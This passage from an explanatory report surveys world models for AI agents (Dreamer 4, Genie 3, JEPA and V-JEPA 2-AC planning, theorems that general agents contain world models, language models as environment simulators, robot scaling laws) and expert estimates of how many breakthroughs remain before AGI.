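Training has three phases. In the first, one network learns to compress each video frame into a set of numbers, and another learns to predict the next frame's numbers from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, the predicting network also learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as collecting wood, and to recognise when a task has succeeded.

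The third phase is RL in imagination. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts what follows, the policy picks another action, and so on. The agent scores each imagined moment t by its return:

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward and v_t is a learned estimate of future reward, similar to the value function that Sutskever thinks language models lack. The discount γ, set at 0.997, makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much weight the rest of the imagined sequence gets relative to the estimate. As in RL on language models, training then makes actions that did better than expected more likely.

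Two precautions make it harder for the agent to exploit errors in the model. A penalty keeps the policy close to the human players' behavior, so the agent mostly stays in situations like those the world model was trained on. The team also used a uniform sample of the recordings to train the world model's predictions, because a model trained mainly on successful clips would predict success too often.

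Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model and trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, trained on about 100 times as much video, rarely got beyond making sticks. Practice in imagination helped more at the harder steps, which suggests that the agent learned something the recordings did not directly show.

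Experienced people find a diamond in about 20 minutes, so a 0.7% success rate is still very low. The agent also followed a fixed list of intermediate tasks. It probably needed the list because, with a discount of 0.997, a reward loses half its value in 231 steps, or under 12 seconds of play. That is much too short to connect chopping down a tree with finding a diamond 20 minutes later.

Dreamer 4's world model did better than its agent. A person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier Minecraft model, only five were possible, and the scene tended to fill with structures that the player had never built. Dreamer 4's model generates each frame from only the last 9.6 seconds, however, so things that have been out of view for longer can change.

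Web videos do not record which actions people took. To test whether a world model could learn from such video, Hafner and colleagues removed the action records from all but 100 hours of their data. The model still predicted the effects of actions almost as well as one trained with all the records, reaching 85% of its score on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. A robot's world model could therefore learn most of what it needs from ordinary video and use a small amount of robot data to learn what the robot's own movements do.

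### Genie: video that responds to actions

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a text description and lets a user move around in it for a few minutes. It produces 24 frames a second and predicts each frame from the earlier ones and the user's latest action. An AI agent can take the user's place and practise in as many scenes as people can describe.

The first Genie, from 2024, learned from videos with no record of actions. One network compares two consecutive frames and summarises the change between them as one of eight codes. Another network predicts the second frame from the earlier frames and the code. Eight codes are far too few to describe a whole image, so the networks learn to use them for the most common kinds of change, such as moving left or jumping. A player can then press a button for each code.

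People can easily inspect generated video, but video that looks right can still be wrong. Hafner and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, write that models like Genie 3 still struggle with the exact physics of objects and often need many chips to run one scene in real time. Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and a single "interact" button, so they could not test it on their Minecraft tasks.

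Wang and colleagues reviewed 200 papers to see how close world models are to replacing conventional simulators. They found that objects in world models appear or vanish without cause, and that the same action can have different effects at different times. A conventional simulator also lets a user look up exactly where a cup is and whether it is touching the table, but only six of the 163 systems they examined do this. An agent practising in the others gets only images, so it needs another model to judge whether it has succeeded, and that model can be wrong too.

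### JEPA: predicting in latent space

LeCun objects to predicting pixels because most of them do not matter. A robot crossing a lawn needs to know where the path goes, but a video generator also has to work out what every blade of grass will look like. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts only in latent space, the compressed representation that the model itself learns. An encoder turns each image o into a list of numbers z, and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and the action. The simplest version of the loss is

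L = ‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖², where z_t = enc(o_t)

A JEPA's prediction error is the squared distance between the representation it predicts and the one its encoder produces when the next image arrives. Dreamer 4 also predicts compressed representations, but its encoder was trained so that a decoder could rebuild the image from them. A JEPA has no decoder, so its encoder can leave out information about the image.

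That freedom allows a failure called collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image. The predictor is then always right and the loss is zero, but the model has learned nothing.

A toy car on a straight track shows why training can lead an encoder to give every input the same output. The car is at position x, and an action a moves it by a plus a random slip with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, z = wx, and the predictor has learned to add wa. The only remaining error comes from the slip, so the average squared-error loss is 0.04w². Training can reduce this loss by shrinking w until it reaches zero, at which point the encoder gives every position the same output.

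The remedy is to constrain how the representations vary across images. If z must have a variance of 1, and the car's positions have a standard deviation of 2, then w has to be 0.5. The loss cannot go below 0.01, but the agent can now work out the car's position from z. The constraint also explains why a JEPA ignores grass. If the encoder used its one number to describe leaves flickering at random beside the track, the predictor's best output would be the average, and the loss would be 1, a hundred times as high as for the car.

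Real representations have hundreds of numbers, so the condition has to cover all of them. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) require the representations to follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. They prove that this shape minimises the worst-case error on tasks not known in advance. Their method, SIGReg, picks random directions, projects a batch of representations onto each one, and measures how far the results are from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder receives a large penalty because it gives the same value for every image, which is far from a bell curve.

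Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a complete world model this way, with the loss

L = ‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

Z is the batch of representations, and λ is the weight of the penalty, which they set to 0.1. Their model has 15 million parameters and trains on one chip in a few hours. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) report in *LeWAM* that, without SIGReg, a simple read-out could recover nothing about the state of the scene from LeWorldModel's representations on a block-pushing task.

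SIGReg prevents complete collapse but is less reliable against partial collapse, in which the representations vary in only some directions. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) searched for partly collapsed batches that would pass the test. With 64-number representations and batches of 256 images, every batch that varied in only 48 of the 64 directions passed, as did 90% of those that varied in only 32. Larger batches helped, but testing more directions did not. They also found that representations from ordinary LeJEPA training fall well short of using every direction equally.

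Das and Chaudhari also question whether an isotropic Gaussian is the right target. Training naturally gives ambiguous images shorter representations, which an isotropic Gaussian does not allow. Their replacement allows them, and it matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test with less than a quarter of the training. The Gaussian therefore seems to be a useful safeguard, but not the ideal shape that Balestriero and LeCun's proof suggests. The proof concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, and real tasks have more structure.

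Another weakness is that the easiest things to predict are those that never change. If the wall behind the track has a different colour in each video, an encoder that outputs the wall's colour will give different outputs across videos but a constant, perfectly predictable output within each one. Its loss is zero, lower than if it output the car's position. Fu and colleagues note that JEPAs can favour such lasting distractions. In their own system, the encoder's output must also help predict which actions the recorded robot took, and the wall's colour doesn't help with that.

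### Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC

The best-known test of these ideas on real robots comes from Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained the model to predict the representation of those parts. To prevent collapse, they used an older method in which a second encoder produces the targets. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, and training does not adjust them directly. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands why.

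Internet video does not show what a robot's own movements do. The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each frame came with the gripper's position, its angle, and how far open it was. The data included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or for success. A failed grasp is as useful as a successful one for learning what actions do, because the predictor needs only examples of actions and their results.

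To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The robot then plans as follows:

1. It encodes the current camera image as z and the goal image as z_g.
2. It samples 800 possible actions at random.
3. For each action, the predictor imagines the resulting representation, and the planner measures its distance from z_g.
4. The planner keeps the best actions, samples 800 new ones around them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
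5. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new image and starts again.

The method can also sample sequences of several actions and compare where each one ends, but in the timed comparison it looked only one action ahead.

The toy car example shows how the rounds narrow down the choice of move. The car is at position 2 and its goal is position 5, so with w = 0.5 their representations are 1 and 2.5. Suppose the planner samples moves of −1, 1, 2.5 and 4. The model predicts representations of 0.5, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, which are 2, 1, 0.25 and 0.5 away from the goal's representation. The best two moves average 3.25, so the planner samples around 3.25 in the next round and soon finds the correct move, 3.

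The robot can tolerate bad predictions because it plans again after each action. In one test the right movement was 10 centimetres, but the model gave the best score to a movement of about 5 centimetres. The robot still moved towards its goal and could use the next image to correct the shortfall.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates human operators, and with a planner that used Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. Each result in the table comes from ten attempts per lab.

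| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

With so few attempts, a difference of 10 or 20 points means little, but the advantage with cups is too large to be luck. Oddly, the robot succeeded more often at moving boxes than at grasping them, though moving a box includes grasping it. Perhaps the attempts differed in difficulty.

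V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action and predicted 8,000 outcomes in that time, or 500 a second. On the same chip, the Cosmos planner took four minutes and predicted 800, or about three a second. Cosmos also works with compressed frames, but they have to hold enough detail to rebuild the video. Some of V-JEPA 2-AC's higher success rate may come from searching ten times as many options rather than from better predictions. But a planner that took four minutes to choose each movement would be useless in practice, so the speed of latent prediction is an advantage.

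Even at 16 seconds per action, the robot is slow, taking up to 18 actions, or nearly five minutes, to pick up an object and place it. It also had help that the success rates don't reflect. For these tasks, people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and the system switched between them at fixed times. The team also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

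Later systems plan much faster. Fu and colleagues trained a small JEPA called LeWAM to predict both the results of actions and the actions themselves. It starts each plan from the predicted actions instead of random ones, then adjusts the plan in the direction that brings the predicted result closer to the goal. In simulation, LeWAM produced 52.5 plans a second, compared with 1.6 for LeWorldModel, and its average success rate on ten tasks was 93.5%, compared with 50.9%. When the goal was 100 steps away, its success rate on four of those tasks fell to 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. The team also ran LeWAM on physical robots, but there it imitated demonstrations instead of planning towards a goal image.

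## Do AI systems need a separate world model?

Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2-AC each have a part that only predicts what happens next. Language models and robots that copy human demonstrations have no such part, but they could still have learned to predict the effects of their actions while training for something else. If so, developers might not need to build a separate world model.

### A theorem about general agents

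*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent that does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment. The proof gives a procedure for recovering that model from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and does not choose at random. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

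Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent. For n above 1, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a robot's grip on a glass holds 70% of the time, and an examiner wants to recover this number from the robot's choices:

1. The examiner offers the robot two goals. Over 100 attempts, the grip must hold either at most r times or more than r times.
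2. The robot's first action commits it to one of the goals, which shows which one it treats as more likely.
3. The examiner repeats this for every r from 0 to 100. At r = 50 a good agent chooses "more than 50", and at r = 90 it chooses "at most 90".
4. The choice switches at r = 70. The chance of at most 69 successes is 45%, and the chance of at most 70 is 54%. Dividing 70 by 100 gives the probability, 0.7.

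An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the error depends on δ. Here is the largest possible error for the glass, calculated from the formula.

| Sub-goals in the longest goal | Agent reaches 90% of the best possible success rate | Agent reaches 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that can sometimes achieve very long goals must have an accurate world model, even if it usually fails. But that model can still be inaccurate about rare events. If the glass shatters once in a thousand grips, an agent that succeeds at 90% of the best possible rate on goals made up of 101 sub-goals could have an estimate of that probability that is off by 0.005, five times the true value.

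Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Such an agent can know that gripping is the best action without knowing how often the grip holds, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover that probability from its choices. They tested a version of the procedure on an agent in an artificial world with 20 states. The agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

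The theorem's main weakness is its choice of goals. Goals such as "hold the glass at most 70 times out of 100" test almost directly whether an agent knows the probability, so an agent that handles all of them well has to know it. A household robot could be very useful without passing this test. Richens and colleagues also give a more natural example, a robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. This robot also has to compare the odds, but much rougher estimates would usually be enough.

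*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The result requires these agents to reach more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent could reach half by tossing a coin between the two goals, and its choices would then reveal nothing. With 100 attempts at the glass, the error is at most about 0.07 if δ is 0.1 and about 0.13 if δ is 0.45.

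Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state, including agents that see nothing. The goals still refer to the true state of the world, so after its first choice a blind agent can move at random and achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could do as well as possible while knowing nothing about the world. The extension therefore doesn't cover a robot that has to judge from its camera whether it has succeeded.

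Both sides of the debate can cite the theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn how its environment behaves, a difficult task that some researchers had hoped it could avoid. They see this as a reason to build world models explicitly, as LeCun proposes. But the theorem applies to agents of any design, so an agent based on a language model would also contain a world model if it became general enough, even if nobody had built one on purpose. The theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent plans with it. It also doesn't show which kind of training produces accurate predictions sooner and from less data.

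### Have language models learned world models?

The best-known evidence that an AI system can form a world model without being given a separate one comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. It never saw a board or the rules, but only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal. A second network could read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity with an error rate of under 2%. When the team altered that activity to flip a piece, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board, so Othello-GPT was using its internal board to choose moves.

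A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues was less encouraging. They generated turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of New York taxi rides, using several methods such as finding the shortest route, and trained transformers on the directions. The models gave valid routes between new pairs of intersections almost every time. But when the team reconstructed the street map implied by those routes, it included streets that do not exist, some of which passed over others. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds.

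The difference probably comes more from the training data than from the network design. A shortest route contains no wrong turns, so a model that learns only from shortest routes never sees how to recover from one. Models trained on random walks through the same streets handled detours much better. Vafa and colleagues also found that an Othello model trained on random games had a coherent picture of the game, while one trained on championship games did not.

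The taxi result is consistent with the theorem, because a model that fails after a detour does not do well on a wide range of goals. It shows that a system can appear to have a good world model on ordinary tests when it has learned only the common cases. Richens and colleagues distinguish a representation of the current state, such as Othello-GPT's board, from a model that predicts the effects of actions, which planning requires.

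### Language models as simulators

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well language models predict a text-based environment's reply, given its history and an agent's next action. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent in a simulated house might open a drawer, and the model must predict what the agent will find. The team compared existing models with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions.

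They also let agents act inside the trained model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The last column gives the success rate of those replays as a percentage of the agents' success rate when they acted in the real environment from the start.

| Environment | Exact predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact predictions, trained Qwen model | Success carried over to the real environment |
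|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 67% |

The near-perfect scores come from the two environments where the model received a full description of the starting state, including details that the agent could not see. WebShop is harder because a model cannot predict what a search will return. When the simulation began with real search results, GPT-4o's score rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

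Variety in the training data helped here too. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini chose its actions in a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's actions, its real success rate fell by half. With a simulator trained on data from four agents, GPT-4o-mini kept 81% of its success rate.

The simulator was useful even in WebShop, where a purchase ends the task and cannot be undone. Agents could check the predicted result before buying and keep shopping if it looked wrong. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%.

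Alibaba's Qwen team did this on a much larger scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). It trained two models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers and Android phones. On the team's own benchmark, where another model graded each prediction against the real response, the larger model practically tied with GPT-5.4, scoring 58.7 out of 100 to GPT-5.4's 58.3. The training raised the larger model's score from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller model's from 47.7 to 56.4. Predicting search results was again the hardest task, with a top score of 37.8.

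The team then used the simulator to train agents by reinforcement learning. To teach them web search, the team invented fictional worlds with consistent facts, so the agents could not answer from memory. On a real search benchmark, the smaller agent's score rose from 34.0% to 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for an agent that had practised with a live search engine.

Agents can therefore learn from a simulated environment, but accurate prediction wasn't the main reason this worked. The team told the simulator to leave full answers out of its search snippets, so the agent learned to open the pages and read them, while the agent with live search opened fewer pages as training went on. In training on software tools, the score on one benchmark fell from 32.4% to 31.5% when the simulator had no such instructions. When the team told it to add errors and incomplete results, the score rose to 36.1%. A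 good simulator seems most valuable when someone knows which of the agent's weaknesses to train.

In another experiment, *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a model to predict how environments respond and then used that same model as the agent. The model improved on all seven agent benchmarks, including a 9-point gain on tool calling, which was not part of the training. Learning to predict can therefore make a better agent without a separate world model, at least when the environment can be described in text.

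### How far ahead can robots plan with a world model?

The case for a separate world model should be stronger in robotics, because robots have to predict physical effects that text describes poorly. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far ahead such models give useful guidance. They combined five existing image and video encoders, including two versions of V-JEPA 2, with small predictors and tested them on simulated robot-arm tasks. At various points in an expert's demonstration, the model predicted the results of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives. The team then checked whether, according to these predictions, the expert's actions led closest to a target later in the demonstration.

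The tasks took 16 to 53 steps, but the models reliably ranked the expert's actions above alternatives only when the target was at most five to ten steps away. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range. When the team replaced the model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, and kept looking five steps ahead, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away.

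This happens because the planner scores actions by how close they bring the imagined scene to the target, but many tasks require a detour. To move a cup to the left, a gripper may first have to go right to reach it. If the planner predicts only five steps ahead, its prediction includes the detour but not the progress that follows.

The robot succeeded 30% of the time when it planned five steps at a time towards an image of the finished task, and 47% of the time when it planned 30 steps ahead with the same amount of computation. It succeeded 76% of the time when given a new target every five steps, but those targets came from an expert's solution to the same task. V-JEPA 2-AC needed photographs of intermediate stages for much the same reason. A robot working alone would have to come up with its own intermediate targets, which Alrasheed and colleagues call an open problem.

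Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested whether scale would help. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including about 6,700 hours with matching actions. The prediction error followed a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is training computation, E is the floor on the error, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. Unlike in the Chinchilla law, the exponent changes as computation grows. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models.

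Abilities appeared in a sensible order as training computation increased. Simulated robots could move an arm to a position after about 10^20 operations, and move it while holding an object after about 3 × 10^20. They began to get around obstacles at about 10^21, and to push objects towards a target at about 10^22. This pattern appeared for obstacles only after the team trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

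However, the models are running out of useful data. According to the fitted constants, the largest run has an error of about 0.223 on recordings from a real robot, and the floor is 0.218. Ten times as much computation would therefore reduce the error by only about 2%. Training on longer predictions lowered the floor, and more varied recordings might lower it further.

*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) changes how the planner scores actions. Most planners compare the goal with a single predicted result, which works poorly when an action has several possible results. Suppose the goal is to move a ball to position 10, and one push sends it to 0 or 10 with equal probability. The average result is 5, which is 5 away from the goal. Another push always sends the ball to 6, which is only 4 away, so the planner chooses that push even though it can never reach the goal.

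Their model, S-JEPA, learns to remove noise from the representation of a future image, given the actions that led to it. To score a plan, it adds noise to the goal and measures how well it can recover the goal if it assumes those actions:

E(a | g) = Σ λ_τ × average of ‖f(g_τ, τ | c, a) − g‖²

Here a is the sequence of actions, g is the goal's representation, and g_τ is the same representation with noise of level τ. The predictor f also receives c, the recent images and actions. The weight given to each noise level is λ_τ, and the average is over random draws of noise. A low score means the goal is a plausible result of the actions. In the ball example, a noisy version of the goal might be 9. Given the first push, the model can infer that the original was probably 10, but given the second, it would predict 6.

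Hu and colleagues adapted S-JEPA with 200 recordings from a real robot arm, then tested it on that arm with five short tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. It completed 85 of 100 trials when given a goal image, compared with 60 for a planner that had the same architecture and training data but used the usual distance. It completed 94 when given typed instructions.

The new score is still limited by how far ahead the model has learned to predict. An S-JEPA model trained to predict half a second ahead ranked actions barely better than chance when the goal was one or two seconds away. A model trained to predict two seconds ahead handled both goals. Longer tasks still need longer predictions or intermediate goals. When an operator typed four instructions in a row, the arm completed all four in 11 of 15 attempts, but a person had divided the task into those steps.

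### Imitation, simulation and general-purpose models

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argued in 2026 for a different route, improving robots through large-scale imitation and conventional simulation. In imitation, people steer robots through many tasks, and a vision-language-action model learns to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. A conventional simulator uses physics rules that programmers wrote, so a robot can practise in it without a learned world model.

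*RoboJEPA* compares its model with two imitation models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0-FAST and π0.5, on a real robot arm. The comparison is loose because RoboJEPA received a photograph of the finished task, while the imitation models received a written instruction.

| Success rate | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 22% | 5% |
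| Lift an object | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 27% | 40% | 53% |

The imitation models did best on the most complicated task, but π0.5 never lifted an object when asked to. Zholus and colleagues suggest that this is because the demonstrations are mostly of picking and placing and rarely include the word "lift". These results support Vedder's view for tasks with plentiful demonstrations, but count against imitation when demonstrations are rare. Conventional simulation could fill some of the gaps, but someone has to build each scene, and soft materials such as cloth are hard to simulate accurately.

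Developers can also combine the approaches. Alrasheed and colleagues used an earlier imitation model, π0, to generate eight sequences of actions and a world model to select one. The success rate on the simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, π0 almost always failed with or without the world model, because it generated no good sequences to select.

The strongest industrial result comes from Google DeepMind, which also has a leading general-purpose model. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company reported in November 2026 that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Earlier Gemini Robotics models turned images and instructions directly into movements. If the new one does too, this result favours Vedder's side. However, production lines suit imitation well because the parts are known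 in advance and the same job repeats all day.

General-purpose models can also control robots without robot training. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks with a simulated humanoid.

*Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes* (Yin, Ou and colleagues, 2026) compared a general-purpose model with separate world models at pushing a block into the position shown in a picture. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 four recorded sequences of pushes. Claude forecast where the block would go each time, then saw the true result and its errors. The researchers put this record at the start of every later request and left the model's weights unchanged. Claude's success rate rose from 12.9% to 65.4%.

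Three separate world models learned the task from 20,000 recorded sequences. On the four block shapes in those recordings, Claude succeeded 67.5% of the time and the best world model 63.0%. On three new shapes, Claude succeeded 62.7% of the time and the world models between 14.7% and 28.7%. Claude also forecast the block's movements more accurately than one of the world models on 32 of 35 problems, though it had an advantage because the test drew its forecasts with the correct shapes. On a real robot arm, Claude succeeded in 10 of 20 trials and V-JEPA 2-AC in 11.

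A world model should have an advantage in new situations, so the result on new shapes is a serious challenge to the case for building one separately. But the test compared breadth of training as much as design. Claude's pretraining data included countless shapes, and perhaps this public benchmark, while the world models' task recordings contained only four shapes. The same imbalance exists at the frontier, where the largest RoboJEPA run used about a ten-thousandth of the computation estimated for GPT-6 Astra. A fair test would need a world model with far broader experience, which RoboJEPA's scaling law suggests will take much more varied recordings as well as more computation.

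## How many breakthroughs do experts think remain?

Published estimates range from none to about half a dozen. Most are remarks from interviews, and each depends on what the speaker means by AGI and by a breakthrough. For example, someone who thinks agents need a separate world model will count one as a remaining breakthrough, while someone impressed by Claude's success at pushing unfamiliar blocks may not.

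### Hassabis: one or two

The most quoted figure comes from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said at Davos in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He expected them to involve continual learning, better memory, context windows that store only what matters, and long-term reasoning and planning. In a separate talk that week, he added learning from a few examples (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Hassabis allowed that scaling existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet that new ones were needed.

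His definition of AGI is one of the strictest in use. It requires every cognitive ability that people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. The system must be able to come up with an important new conjecture, not just prove one, or with a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He would also require physical skill. The proofs of autumn 2026 don't meet his standard, because people had posed all three problems.

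By April 2026, Hassabis was less sure that anything was missing. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he put the odds that any big ideas were left to find at about 50-50, and said there were at most one or two. His list of what might be missing was now continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and more consistent performance across tasks.

He said "one or two" both times, which hides how much his estimate changed. Suppose "if pushed" in January meant a 70% chance that new ideas were needed, with one and two equally likely. He would then have expected 1.05 breakthroughs on average. Three months later, at 50%, he would have expected 0.75, a drop of more than a quarter.

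Hassabis's list of missing capabilities also changed. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. A year later he put continual learning first and replaced "reasoning" with "long-term reasoning", which makes sense given how much reasoning models had improved. Each list has more items than the number of breakthroughs he thinks are needed. He may think that one idea would fill several gaps. For example, a good method for deciding what to remember could improve memory, continual learning and the use of context. He may also expect ordinary engineering to fill some gaps.

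Hassabis seems to count only large advances as breakthroughs. In another interview, summarised in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he spoke of "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs". Epoch AI estimates that the transformer equalled almost two years of average progress in methods. Someone who counted smaller inventions could give a much higher number than Hassabis while agreeing with him about what research remains.

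### LeCun, Sutton and Carmack

Kahn reports that Yann LeCun thinks large language models will never reach humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach is needed. LeCun therefore has no reason to count the breakthroughs still to be added to them. He said such models had succeeded "because language is easy". He pointed out that they can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

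Hassabis disagrees with LeCun. He told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of AGI, and that the only question was whether they would be the only one. The evidence so far favours Hassabis. Language models have learned to simulate text-based environments, and one has matched dedicated world models at a simple physical task, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's "never". But LeCun's examples of what is missing are still good, and his standard is human-level intelligence in the physical world, where AI systems are weakest.

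Richard Sutton judges that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to the summary of his August 2026 podcast with Sequoia Capital. He may have had components in mind, because in a 2022 paper he divided an intelligent agent into four parts: perception, a policy that chooses actions, a value function, and a world model. The fraction does not imply that three breakthroughs remain, because Sutton says a reliable method of continual deep learning would complete several parts of his planned OaK design at once.

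The boldest estimate came from John Carmack, the programmer whose company Sutton left to found Oak Lab. In 2022, before ChatGPT, he guessed that only a handful of key insights remained, each simple enough to write on the back of an envelope. He did not say what they were, so nobody can tell whether reasoning models have since provided one of them.

### Amodei and Brockman: perhaps none

Dario Amodei thinks the present approach may already be sufficient. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he had written down in 2017. According to this hypothesis, clever new methods matter little compared with seven factors: the amount of computation, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training objective that can keep scaling, and two kinds of technique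 that keep the calculations stable.

Amodei's main evidence is the history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and its abilities were much more general. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern with a rough version of linear regression, although nobody had trained it to do that. Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning (RL) as companies extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He accepts that models need far more data than people do and calls this a puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't matter.

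Amodei is less certain than his reputation suggests. He said only that present methods "may just be enough". His main technical doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also said that AGI had not arrived. His standard, the "country of geniuses", is a system with the intellectual ability of a Nobel Prize winner that can use any software people use for digital work and can interact with the physical world.

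Amodei's argument has two weaknesses. The public evidence that RL generalises broadly is weaker than the evidence that pretraining does, and the failed research papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote show how much worse agents can be when no program checks the result. The hypothesis is also broad enough, since it includes "an objective function that can scale", that a newly invented training method could count as an example of it. If such a method made continual learning possible, Hassabis might call it a breakthrough and Amodei might say that nothing new had been needed.

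When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). This was his personal opinion. OpenAI is not officially calling the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

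It is unclear which definition of AGI Brockman had in mind. Constantin says OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, while Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

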